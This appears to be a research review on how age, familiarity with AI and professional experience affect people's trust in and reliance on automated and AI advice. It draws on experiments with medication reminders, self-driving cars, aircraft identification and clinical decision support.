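Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, has close ties to the study. Five of the paper's seven affiliations are with Google or Google DeepMind, and Google's ethics board reviewed the survey. The data are proprietary to Google Research, so outside researchers can't freely reanalyse the responses. However, the finding that young adults distrust a chatbot's correct answers doesn't obviously promote the company. The published table of participants contains an error, since it gives the Millennials an average age of 24.7 when the youngest was 27.

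### Ratings after a failure

People's trust in a system that always works is a poor guide to how they react when it fails. Researchers have used short written scenarios and videos to compare how older and younger people react to failures.

In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues compared 59 students, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 older civilians. The students and cadets were about 19 on average and the older civilians about 70. Each participant read 16 stories about people using automated devices. In one, a pacemaker adjusted correctly to its owner's activity. In another, a weather radio meant to warn of storms within 15 miles sounded an alarm for one more than 500 miles away. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

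| Average trust rating | Students | Cadets | Older civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device worked | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Device failed | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Across all the stories, the older civilians gave higher ratings on average than the students (5.0 against 4.6). But the students trusted the working devices more than the older civilians did, and the failing devices much less. The overall comparison therefore depends on how many of the stories end in failure, and a researcher who used only working devices would have concluded that young people were more trusting.

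The usual explanation for older people's steadier trust, a decline in working memory, doesn't fit this experiment well. Participants had just read about the failure when they gave their rating, and the cadets, who were as young as the students, didn't lower their ratings for failing devices either. Pak and colleagues suggest that military culture teaches cadets to trust authority and teammates, but didn't measure this.

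Each of the 16 stories involved a different device, so the groups may have been reacting partly to the devices themselves. For example, if older people think highly of the devices that failed, their ratings will stay high for reasons unrelated to how they respond to failure.

Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in a later experiment, *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, by using one kind of product throughout. They gave 86 younger and 52 older adults eight stories about self-driving cars. The stories varied in whether the car failed, how risky the journey was and whether the driver had a physical impairment. This time participants rated how much they themselves would trust the car.

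The age groups showed no clear overall difference in trust. Both trusted the car less when it failed, but younger people lowered their ratings more. The evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.027). The two groups responded similarly to the riskiness of the journey. In their summary of earlier research, Cohn and colleagues nevertheless list this experiment among those in which younger adults showed less trust.

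In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (2022), Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues showed videos of an automated car to 36 people in Germany, 19 aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over. They asked the participants to imagine crossing an empty parking space as the car approached. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let the pedestrian cross. In the first 18 videos, the lights always matched the car's movements. In the next 18, the lights contradicted the car's movements six times.

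Older participants gave the lights an average trust rating of 5.17 out of 7, compared with 4.29 for younger participants. After the malfunctions, trust fell in both groups. The study found no reliable difference in how far it fell, but with only 36 participants it could easily have missed one. Ratings of the lights' usefulness and of satisfaction with them fell less among older participants.

Before the videos, the two groups scored almost the same on questionnaires about their interest in technology and their general willingness to trust automation. The age difference appeared only when they rated a particular product. One reason may be that an extra signal is more useful to pedestrians whose eyesight or reactions have declined. But the trust questionnaire had only three items and was not very reliable, so it may have missed an existing difference.

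### Why the results point in different directions

Older people's views of a technology depend heavily on what it does for them. In the experiment by Pak and colleagues, the older civilians gave transport technology an average rating of 6.3 but health technology only 3.8. The students' ratings differed much less (5.0 and 4.0). The researchers suggest that older people welcome anything that might help them keep driving, because they would lose their independence if they had to stop.

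Older people also seem to care about how much control they keep. Biassoni and Gnerre (2024), in *Understanding Elderly Drivers' Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reviewed 20 studies of drivers aged 60 and over. These drivers generally liked blind-spot monitors and reversing cameras, which provide information and leave the driving to them, but were more doubtful about systems that steer for them. Control mattered even more to the cadets, who rated devices that provided information 5.8 on average and devices that made decisions or acted by themselves 3.5. Neither the students nor the older civilians showed this difference overall.

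The wording of a question can emphasise control or leave it out. Rovira and colleagues cite an opinion survey in which 41% of older adults and 21% of younger adults said they would be very concerned about riding in self-driving vehicles if no other vehicles were available. To answer, people had to imagine losing the option to drive. The stories in the experiment were about only one car on one journey, and the age gap in trust largely disappeared.

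Smaller changes in wording may matter too. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had little or no trust in AI. Three months earlier, 50% had given one of the two lowest answers when NORC asked about trust in the information that AI provides. The polls differ in other ways, but some people may trust a chatbot's answers while distrusting AI as a technology or the companies that make it.

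Studies also define "young" differently. Some of the earlier studies that Cohn and colleagues cite compare people aged 13 to 24 with people aged 40 to 60, while others compare 18-year-olds with 72-year-olds. A 35-year-old would be in the younger group in the pedestrian experiment but in the older group in a customer-service chatbot study that compared Millennials with Gen Z. If trust rises and falls several times across adulthood, as the accuracy ratings and the NORC poll suggest, the choice of age bands can determine which group appears more trusting.

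Different age bands can't explain all of the disagreement between studies. Millennials aged 27 to 42 gave the highest accuracy ratings in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, while in NORC's poll, people aged 30 to 44 expressed the least trust in AI. The age ranges are nearly the same, but the Millennials judged particular answers and the poll respondents judged AI's information in general.

The older people in these experiments may also be more experienced with technology than most people their age. All the participants studied by Cohn and colleagues had used voice technology before and completed the experiment online. In the self-driving experiment, the older group scored an average of 26 out of 30 on a test of computer proficiency, close to the younger group's 29. Yet Pew found that only 23% of Americans over 65 use chatbots. Experiments that leave out the least experienced older people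 probably overstate how much older people in general trust AI, because non-users trust it much less than users do.

The younger samples can be unusual too. Rovira and colleagues recruited their younger group, which included people as old as 51, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. This group scored higher than the older group on a questionnaire about potential for complacency towards automation. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, with data from 2012, older adults had scored higher than students. In Pak and colleagues' 2015 data, older and younger people scored about the same. The apparent reversal may reflect a change in attitudes as automation became more common, or just the switch from students to online workers.

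An organisation that requires its staff to use a decision-support system may learn more from a sample of experienced users than from a national survey, because its staff can't opt out of using the system. But most people in these experiments were rating a product they might use in private life, and had no responsibility for the result.

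## Do older and younger people use automated advice differently?

In some experiments, older adults followed faulty automation more often than younger adults, but in others the two groups did about equally well. Very few researchers have compared people in their thirties with people in their fifties, although employers would learn the most from that comparison.

Nearly all of this research predates chatbots. The automated aids gave reminders, monitored gauges or ranked options. Researchers tended to report how accurate people were with the aid, or how often they agreed with it, instead of separate rates for accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

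### A medication reminder that was sometimes wrong

*Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system* (Ho, 2005) reports the experiment that researchers cite most often as evidence of an age difference. Younger and older adults followed a simulated medication schedule while a computer told them which medicines to take, when and at what dose. The computer sometimes failed to give a reminder or gave the wrong dose.

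Older adults missed more doses than younger adults when the computer failed to remind them (omission errors) and took more wrong doses when it told them to (commission errors), according to a summary by Ho, Kiff and colleagues in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*. These errors were more common when the computer was highly reliable, but older adults still made them frequently when it was right only 67.5% of the time. The summary gives no error rates or effect size, so it doesn't show how large the age difference was.

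The older adults made more errors than the younger ones despite monitoring the computer more, which rules out complacency in the sense of too little monitoring. They seem to have had trouble recognising that the computer's advice was wrong.

Some of the older participants' extra reliance may have been reasonable. If an older participant can remember the right dose 60% of the time and a younger one 80% of the time, following a computer that is right in 67.5% of cases would help the older person but not the younger one. To rule this out, researchers need to know how well each person does without the aid.

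### Does a heavier workload widen the gap?

Ho and colleagues concluded from the medication study and a handful of earlier experiments that age differences in reliance appear only when people have a lot to do. In a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua, participants had to track a target, manage fuel and supervise an automated system that monitored the aircraft. Both age groups often missed the automation's failures when it was highly reliable, but older adults missed more. Hardy and colleagues found no age difference when they gave participants only two tasks in a flight simulation. There was also no age difference in another experiment with one or two tasks.

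This comparison is between separate experiments that differed in more than workload. Participants' own workload ratings are also inconclusive. Older adults in the medication experiment rated their workload higher than younger adults did, but those in the three-task flight simulation did not, even though they missed more failures. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Tech thesis, found that the two age groups trusted an automated aid about equally but relied on it to different degrees, which it attributed to differences in perceived workload.

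McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) tested the effect of workload more directly by varying it while participants used an aid that was right 70% of the time. Under a heavy workload, younger adults followed the aid more, even when doing so hurt their performance. Older adults followed it at fairly high rates whatever the workload. A heavier workload could therefore narrow the gap between the age groups by making younger people behave more like older ones.

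### The same accuracy in twice the time

Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, compared 40 students (average age 18) with 42 older adults (average age 70). Participants had to pick the friendly unit and enemy unit that were closest together on a grid while watching for a particular radio call sign.

An automated table gave the distances between units. One version listed all nine possible pairs, and the other listed only the best three, with the shortest distance at the top. The distances were wrong in one trial out of five. Participants could check the table against the grid, which stayed on the screen. The figures below are the percentages of trials in which they picked the right pair.

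| | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, distances correct | 63% | 62% |
| Full list, distances wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Shortlist, distances correct | 80% | 73% |
| Shortlist, distances wrong | 44% | 44% |

Wrong distances lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points in both groups when participants had the full list. With the shortlist, accuracy fell by 36 points among students and 29 points among older adults. There was no statistically reliable age difference in accuracy.

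The table gives only upper limits on over-reliance and under-reliance, because people can also pick the wrong pair on their own. With the shortlist, each group accepted wrong advice in at most 56% of the trials in which the aid failed. Students rejected correct advice in at most 20% of the other trials, and older adults in at most 27%. The true rates could be much lower, but the experiment had no condition without the aid to compare against.

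The result also does not rule out a fairly large age difference. The two groups' averages were the same on the trials with a wrong shortlist, but with so few participants, the data are compatible with a true gap of about 14 percentage points in either direction.

Older adults had 20 seconds for each trial and students had 10, because people's reactions slow with age. The older adults took about 10 seconds on average, nearly twice as long as the students, so many of their answers would have come too late under the students' limit. They were as accurate as the students, which is encouraging for an organisation that can let people work at their own pace, but this result is little guide to how they would perform in an operations room where everyone has the same deadline.

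Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their potential for complacency, and older adults scored higher. Age explained 15.5% of the variation in those scores, but only 0.9% of the variation in a combined speed and accuracy measure of complacent behaviour with the shortlist. In the medication experiment, the questionnaire showed no age difference, although the age groups behaved differently. In both cases, an organisation that used the questionnaire to decide which staff need closer supervision would have picked the wrong people.

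### When the automation does more of the work

Automation that takes over more of a task usually helps people more when it works and hurts them more when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. When the automation fails, a person who has left most of the thinking to it must suddenly resume the task, which should be especially hard for someone with less working memory.

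Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016) looked for this effect in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults* and did not find it. Older adults did better with more automation when it was right, and its failures did not hurt them more than the failures of simpler automation did.

Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*, suggested three reasons: the workload was low, so participants could recover easily; the automation did not take over enough of the task; and the task was military, which may have put off civilians and made them rely on themselves.

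Textor therefore ran an experiment in which younger and older adults dispatched taxis under a low or high workload. The automation varied in how much of the deciding it did, up to nearly all of it. This time its failures lowered accuracy in both age groups, but no more among older adults than among younger ones. Accuracy dropped only when the workload was low, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues' account would suggest. Perhaps people under a heavy workload were already doing so badly that wrong advice could make little difference.

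These three experiments all come from Richard Pak's research group at Clemson University, so they are not fully independent. Two are master's theses. Null results often stay in theses because journals prefer positive findings, so the published literature may make older people look more vulnerable to automation than they are.

### The working-memory explanation

Working memory is the limited store in which people hold information while they use it, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Its decline with age is a leading explanation for older adults' over-reliance, although Pak and McLaughlin's group noted in 2016 that nobody had tested this explanation.

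McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the handling of an automation error into detecting it, understanding it and correcting it. Rovira and colleagues describe how a limited working memory could interfere along the way. Imagine that a reminder tells someone to take two tablets when the prescription says one. To deal with this properly, the person has to go through four steps:

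1. **Notice the failure.** They must keep the prescribed dose in mind, or look it up, and compare it with the advice.
2. **Remember earlier failures.** They must recall that the reminder was also wrong on Monday and did not come at all on Thursday.
3. **Update their estimate of the system.** They must weigh those failures against all the correct reminders and judge how far to trust the next one.
4. **Generate an alternative.** They must work out what to take instead, perhaps while they are cooking or talking to somebody.

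A person who follows the advice without checking it avoids all of this effort. Ho and colleagues treat checking as an additional task, which can take so much reasoning that the person would have been quicker without the automation.

The account also explains how older adults could monitor a system more and still miss its errors. If they forget what they read more quickly, they need to look again more often, and they remember less from each look to compare with the advice. In eleven households that tested Honeywell's home-monitoring system for older people, most users still checked its reports daily after several months, although nobody required them to. This is consistent with the account, but Honeywell's own staff reported it, and there was no younger group for comparison.

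### Which parts of the explanation have researchers tested?

The explanation holds only if working memory declines with age and people with less of it rely more on faulty advice. The evidence for the decline is good. In Leidheiser's experiment, the students averaged 38 out of 75 on a test of remembering letters while doing sums, and the older adults averaged 23.

The evidence that this leads to over-reliance is much weaker. Older adults with better working memory were more accurate at the targeting task. Working memory explained 18% of the variation in their accuracy with the full list and 11% with the shortlist. But it did not predict Leidheiser's measure of complacency. After he accounted for age, working memory explained only another 1.3% of the variation in that measure, which could easily be due to chance.

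The 2016 experiment fits even less well with the theory that poor working memory causes people to accept wrong advice. Older adults with better working memory did better than the others when the automation was right, but all of them did poorly when it was wrong. If the theory were right, working memory should have mattered most when the automation was wrong.

The results for young adults are mixed too. Leidheiser cites an experiment by Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin in which good working memory protected people against the effects of faulty automation, particularly when they had more to do. He also cites an experiment by Saqer and colleagues in which working memory did not predict how well young adults performed with automation. A link among young adults would make the mechanism plausible, but it wouldn't show that the mechanism causes differences between age groups.

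Researchers have studied some of the four steps much more than others. They have often measured whether people catch a failure, which tests the outcome of the first step, but they have rarely established whether a person who missed one had forgotten the right value or accepted the advice for some other reason. The second step is an inference. None of these experiments asked participants to recall the system's earlier failures and then checked whether those who forgot more of them also relied on it more.

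There is some direct evidence for the third step. Sanford and Maule asked people to find faults in three machines, one of which caused 60% of the faults, another 30% and the last 10%. Younger adults learned to check the machine with the most faults first, but older adults did not. This could be because older adults had poor memory for where the faults had occurred, or because they habitually checked the machines in the same order. The machines did not give advice, so the result may not apply to decision-support systems.

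Older adults may also just need longer to learn how reliable a system is. Leidheiser cites work by Sanchez and colleagues (2014) in which older adults took longer to adjust their reliance, but the age difference eventually disappeared. If that is right, a short laboratory session exaggerates the age difference an employer would see among staff who use the same system every day. The difference would still matter after a software update, when everyone has to learn the system's weaknesses again.

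The fourth step is also mostly an inference. Generating alternatives uses working memory, but these experiments did not separate people who noticed a failure but could not think of a better answer from people who never noticed it.

Slower thinking could explain some of the same findings. On a test of mental speed in Leidheiser's experiment, older adults took about 1.8 seconds per item and students took 1.1. People who take longer to compare advice with the evidence will more often run out of time and accept it, however good their memory is. Leidheiser gave the older adults twice as much time as the students, and they relied on the aid no more than the students did, which is consistent with this explanation. But he did not test any older adults with the shorter limit, so the extra time may not have affected how much they relied on the aid.

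People may also choose an easier method even when they could manage a harder one. Chen and Sun asked younger and older adults to sell goods at a simulated yard sale. Older sellers more often used a simple strategy that did not require comparing each offer with earlier ones. People who have learned to save effort this way might follow automated advice for the same reason. If so, higher stakes should change their behaviour more than a memory aid would. Participants in the targeting task faced no penalty for mistakes, and Leidheiser notes earlier evidence that people depend less on automation when errors have worse consequences.

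### Advice from chatbots and other recent AI

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare how often people of different ages accept a language model's wrong answers and reject its correct ones. The four-generation study by Cohn and colleagues doesn't make this comparison, because every answer it showed was accurate, and participants only said whether they would check it and didn't have to do so. It is therefore unclear whether older people are more easily misled by a chatbot.

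The results of the earlier experiments may not apply to chatbots. The aids in those experiments mostly gave a dose, a distance or a warning, and participants could often find evidence of an error on the same screen. A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose, and a user who doubts them may have to search elsewhere or rely on what they already know. Knowledge is often better preserved with age than speed or working memory. In Leidheiser's study, older adults scored 36 out of 40 on a vocabulary test, compared with 29 for students. Older people could therefore be better at spotting errors that general knowledge exposes.

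In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak et al. (2012) gave younger and older adults a decision aid for managing diabetes. For some of them, the aid was slightly human-like, as chatbots are. This changed how much both age groups depended on the aid, but it affected trust mainly among the younger adults. A human-like manner might therefore change how much older users depend on advice without changing their trust ratings.

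### People of working age

Most people who check automated advice for a living are between about 25 and 65. Leidheiser recruited students and people aged 65 to 75, so his experiment left out almost all of that age range. The older adults were also unusually well educated, and half had a master's degree or a doctorate.

Leidheiser's experiment compared only very young and fairly old adults, so it can't show how over-reliance changes between those ages. Leidheiser cites earlier research in which working memory declined significantly after 60. If the decline starts that late and it causes over-reliance, a 55-year-old should be no more prone to over-reliance than a 30-year-old. If the decline is instead steady from early adulthood, the gap between those two people would be about half as large as the gap between Leidheiser's groups.

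*The Effect of Age and Advice Accuracy on Compliance with Decision Support* (Vallance, 2003) compared 24 people aged 20 to 40 with 24 aged 41 to 69 on a task meant to resemble airport baggage screening. The participants were closer to the working population. They were volunteers who met the minimum age and education requirements for a baggage screener.

In each of 30 trials, participants chose which of four dark grey circles stood out most from a black background. They then saw the choice of a computer assistant called CAL and could keep or change their own. After that, they saw the correct answer. CAL was wrong once for half of the people in each age group and 20 times for the other half.

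The two groups agreed with CAL in about 17 and 18 of the 30 trials on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.235). Vallance had expected the older group to follow CAL less, because several earlier studies had found that older people had more negative attitudes to computers. Based on the working-memory explanation, one would expect them to follow it more. CAL's accuracy explained about 85% of the variation in how often people agreed with it, and age explained about 3% of the rest.

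Both groups agreed with CAL much less when it was usually wrong, so the older participants could evidently update their estimate of its accuracy. But they had unusually good conditions for doing so, because they learned the correct answer after every trial. Baggage screeners, by contrast, don't find out about most of the items they miss.

Vallance counted every trial in which the participant's final answer matched CAL's, even when the participant had chosen that answer independently. Her total therefore has the same weakness as the agreement rates of the invented reviewers Ana and Ben, and could hide an age difference in over-reliance or under-reliance. Her answer sheets recorded first and final choices, so she could have calculated over-reliance and under-reliance.

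With 24 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in agreement of two trials out of 30. A gap of that size might matter in a job where people make thousands of decisions. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a small age difference (a fifth of a standard deviation). None of the experiments described above with known group sizes comes near that number.

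Working reviewers differ from these volunteers in other ways that could cancel or reverse an effect of age. A 58-year-old radiologist has read scans for decades, while a 28-year-old colleague may have used AI since medical school. Giving both of them an unfamiliar task with grey circles leaves out the older radiologist's experience with scans, which may be what helps her reject a wrong recommendation.

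## Is the difference due to age, or to familiarity and skill?

In the largest experiment on this question, age made almost no difference to how often people changed their answers after seeing AI advice, while familiarity with AI made a modest difference. Doctors with more professional experience are less likely to change their minds when an AI system's advice differs from their own judgment. Older people tend to be less familiar with AI but more experienced in their profession, so a simple comparison of age groups combines influences that may have opposite effects.

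### What one survey can't tell apart

No analysis of a single survey taken in 2026 can separate the effect of ageing from the effect of birth year, because people who are 40 years older were also born 40 years earlier.

Repeating the survey in 2036 helps less than one might expect. Researchers could then make three comparisons, but each one mixes two effects:

- **Younger and older people in the same year** differ in age and cohort.
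- **The same people ten years apart** differ in age and period.
- **People who are 30 in 2026 and people who are 30 in 2036** differ in cohort and period.

Let *a* be the effect of being one year older, *c* the effect of being born one year later, and *p* the effect of taking the survey one year later. If these effects are steady, the three comparisons measure *a* − *c*, *a* + *p* and *c* + *p*. But *a* − *c* is the difference between the other two, so the researchers have only two pieces of information about three unknowns. They could add any number to *a* and *c*, subtract it from *p*, and fit the data equally well. Repeated surveys can reveal a sudden jump in every age group, but researchers have to assume something about at least one of the three effects to divide a steady trend among them.

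Pew's figures on chatbot use probably show a period effect. Between 2024 and 2026, use rose by 11 percentage points both among adults under 30 and among those over 65. The birth years covered by each age band shifted by only two years in that time, which can hardly account for such a rise. The slightly different wording of the question may have contributed.

The term "digital native" implies a cohort effect, in which growing up with a technology changes how a person deals with it for life. If that is true, today's 25-year-olds will still differ from today's 65-year-olds when they reach that age, whereas they will come to resemble them if the difference is due to age.

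Cohn and colleagues apply the term to Gen Z, born between 1997 and 2012, because its members grew up with the internet and social media. But the oldest were about 25 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they did not grow up with chatbots. Years of using social media may or may not help a person spot a chatbot's mistakes.

The statistical models that Cohn and colleagues compared can't separate cohort from age either. Age in years fitted ratings of the system's honesty better than generation did, and generation fitted ratings of how unbiased it was better than age in years did. This probably means only that the honesty ratings followed a straight line with age more closely.

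Researchers can avoid part of this problem by directly measuring the trait that cohort is meant to represent. For example, if they suspect that young people treat AI advice differently because they know more about AI, they can ask all participants what they know about it.

### How familiarity can look like age

In an invented example, people who are highly familiar with AI accept 15% of wrong advice, and everyone else accepts 30%. These rates are the same at every age. But 80% of the younger group are highly familiar with AI, compared with 30% of the older group.

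| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Highly familiar with AI | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong advice accepted by highly familiar people | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong advice accepted by less familiar people | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong advice accepted by the whole group | 18% | 25.5% |

The younger group accepts wrong advice at a rate of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%, and the older group at a rate of 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%. Age has no effect in this example, yet the older group's rate is 7.5 percentage points higher. A manager who saw only the bottom row might supervise all older staff more closely. That would waste effort on the 30% of older staff who are highly familiar with AI and miss the 20% of younger staff who are not.

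The comparison can even make older people look worse at resisting wrong advice when, at the same level of familiarity, they are better at it. Suppose older people accepted 10% of wrong advice if they were highly familiar and 25% if they were not, and that both rates were lower than those of equally familiar younger people. As a group they would still accept 20.5%, more than the younger group's 18%.

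Comparing people with the same level of familiarity solves this only if the researchers measure familiarity well. If a questionnaire put one in five of the people in the table in the wrong category, the younger people it labeled highly familiar would accept about 16% of wrong advice and the older people about 21%, because a larger share of the older people with that label would have got it by mistake. A researcher would then report an age difference "after controlling for familiarity" even though age had no effect.

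### Confounder or route?

Familiarity could explain the gap in the table in two ways. If older people know less about AI because they finished school and learned their jobs before it was common, familiarity is a confounder, meaning that it differs between the age groups but ageing did not cause the difference. If growing older makes people less familiar with AI, perhaps because they retire and no longer have an employer who introduces new software, familiarity is a mediator, meaning that ageing contributes to the gap by reducing familiarity.

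The table would look the same whether familiarity is a confounder or a route through which ageing affects the acceptance of wrong advice. Ageing adds nothing to that acceptance in the first case and the full 7.5 points in the second. A researcher who adjusts for familiarity will find no age effect in either case. That result shows that age doesn't matter among equally familiar people, but not whether people accept wrong advice more often as they grow older.

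If the gap between age groups is caused by a confounder such as familiarity or skill, it should shrink as people who learned to use AI early in life reach old age, whereas a gap caused by ageing itself would return in every generation.

An employer could narrow the gap in either case by making staff more familiar with AI, if familiarity itself improves their judgement. But careful people may be more likely both to read about AI and to check its answers. If so, a course on AI would do little to make careless staff check its answers.

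Age can also affect how people respond to AI advice through professional experience, but this effect may work in the opposite direction. Older professionals have usually had more years of practice. If practice makes people better at rejecting wrong advice, growing older would help them in this way even as it slowed their thinking or reduced their working memory.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

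Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background directly in their aircraft-identification experiment. About 1,000 participants came from each of Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented only city-dwellers. Participants were aged 18 to 93, with an average age of 46.5, so unlike most experiments on older adults, this one included many people of working age.

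Participants first practised on five clear images without a time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. They had 10 seconds to answer the easier questions and 7 seconds to answer the harder ones.

The researchers scored AI background on a scale from 0 to 1. For familiarity, they asked whether participants had heard about AI from friends, family or the news. For experience, they asked about programming, and whether participants had used a particular application and thought it involved AI. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both completely right.

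Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to follow a three-stage curve as knowledge of it increased. People who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it. Those who knew a little would rely on it too much, because they would think they understood it without seeing its limits. Those who knew the most would be better at judging when to follow it and when to check. The table shows how often an otherwise average participant would switch answers after receiving AI advice, as predicted by their statistical models.

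| | Lowest score | Peak of the curve | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| AI background (combined) | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four curves rise and then fall, as predicted. The differences are modest, and no model explained more than about 2% of the variation in people's decisions to switch, so knowing a person's AI background would give an employer little help in predicting how they would respond to a particular recommendation.

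Age mattered even less. In the models that include AI background, the age coefficient was −0.001 or closer to zero, with a standard error of 0.002. Given the margin of error, people 40 years apart in age could differ by roughly three percentage points in either direction. In the simpler model of responses to AI advice, which did not include AI background, older people switched slightly less often, by under two points over 40 years. Women, by comparison, switched about three points more often than men.

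Switching differed so little by age that there was almost no gap for AI background to explain. The experiment supports the view that age matters little, but it doesn't show that familiarity explains the age differences found elsewhere.

Two age groups could switch equally often and still differ in over-reliance and under-reliance. Because of the curve, groups with different AI backgrounds could also have similar switching rates. Suppose 70% of an older group have the lowest AI background, 25% are at the peak and 5% have the highest, while the shares in a younger group are 20%, 60% and 20%. Using the rates in the bottom row of the table, the older group would switch in about 21% of rounds and the younger group in about 22%. The rates are close because the younger group has more people at the peak, who switch most, but also more with the highest AI background, who switch least.

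### Does a little knowledge make people over-rely?

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They draw on Sanchez and Dunning's (2018) work on the "beginner's bubble", the overconfidence people develop after learning a little about something new.

The shape of the curve fits this account, and so does the fact that familiarity produced the highest peak. A person can become familiar with AI in this sense just by hearing about it often, which might make them feel knowledgeable without teaching them much.

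But the account also requires that people in the middle of the curve overestimate their knowledge of AI and switch because of it. To test that, researchers would have to ask people how well they understood AI and compare the answers with a good test of what they knew. Horowitz and Kahn gave a quiz but did not ask for a matching self-assessment. Other explanations would produce a similar curve. For example, people who paid little attention to the survey might have done badly on the quiz and kept their first answers because that was quicker. This would lower switching at the bottom of the scale even if those people were not wary of AI.

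The curve's peak is also hard to locate. The simple averages peak at an AI background score of about 0.2, which is typical of the participants. The full model's coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, higher than the scores of more than three-quarters of the participants. If the full model is right, the people most inclined to switch knew more about AI than most of the public, so "a little knowledge" describes them poorly.

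The drop at the highest scores also looks weaker than reported. The model's coefficients give the reported 16% only for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary of the data, they give about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. The low figure for knowledge is based on the few people who got both quiz questions right.

The main results combine good and bad switches, so they show that people in the middle of the scale followed more advice, but not that they followed too much.

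An appendix comes closer to answering that question by looking at switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of these switches were improvements at the lowest levels of AI background, and nearly 70% were at higher levels. This gives better evidence than the curve does that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad. But it leaves out the people who refused to switch, so it can't show how much good advice they rejected.

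The preprint dates from June 2023, so most participants' experience was with older kinds of AI. Many people who knew little about AI then have since used a chatbot. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the curve, some of them will have moved from wariness towards the peak of automation bias. The rapid growth in chatbot use among people over 65 could then make that group more inclined to follow AI advice for a while.

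### Skill at the task

Knowing about AI is different from knowing about the task. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance without knowing how an image classifier works. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* treats the two as separate kinds of expertise, and adds skill in data analysis as a third. It notes that people who know their field well have less need for an explanation of each recommendation, because they can judge the case from the raw data.

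In the aircraft experiment, participants who got every practice round right switched in 18% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. The researchers' description of the AI made little difference to the worst performers, but the best performers switched in about 20% of rounds when the algorithm was described as thoroughly tested and 16% when it was described as still in training.

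These practice scores are a better measure of confidence than of skill. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. If everyone had had the same 53% chance of getting each answer right, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 1.12, close to the actual 1.21. Many of the people with perfect scores had therefore probably just been lucky. But they knew their scores, and may have trusted themselves more as a result. Horowitz and Kahn also use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence.

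Doctors provide a better test, because their skill takes years to acquire. In *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), 52 dermatologists looked at 25 images of skin lesions, decided whether each should be cut out, and then saw a computer's recommendation. When the computer disagreed with them, they changed their decision 24% of the time. Less experienced doctors were more likely to change their decision, though the relationship was weak. Doctors who felt sure of their first decision were less likely to change it.

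Relying more on advice can be a reasonable response to knowing less, as with the older adults in the medication experiment. Inexperienced doctors also seem to have more to gain from advice. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians each worked through eight difficult cases, first with textbooks and web searches and then with diagnostic software. The software reduced missed diagnoses from 28% to 15% of cases, and junior clinicians improved more than senior ones. Because the software generally helped, the study provides little evidence of how either group would have handled wrong advice.

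Rosbach and colleagues found a clearer effect of experience among pathologists. They sorted the experts into four experience bands (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and more than 15). Each step up was associated with giving the AI's estimate 0.06 less weight (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The most experienced band would therefore give it about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced, a large difference when the average weight was 0.51. But only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, so the comparison depends mostly on the other three bands.

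The researchers recorded the pathologists' ages but did not include them in this analysis. A pathologist with more than 15 years of experience is rarely under 40, so the apparent effect of experience could partly be an effect of age or cohort. Still, the more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI than their junior colleagues did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ageing made professionals defer to machines and nothing offset it.

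Relying less on AI advice helps only when the advice is wrong, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced doctors may also underuse good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) shows how serious that underuse can be. In the study, 223 German dermatologists classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. They had 15 years of experience on average, and some had as many as 50.

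| The dermatologist's first answer and the AI's advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) | 487 (86%) |
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) | 1,245 (90%) |

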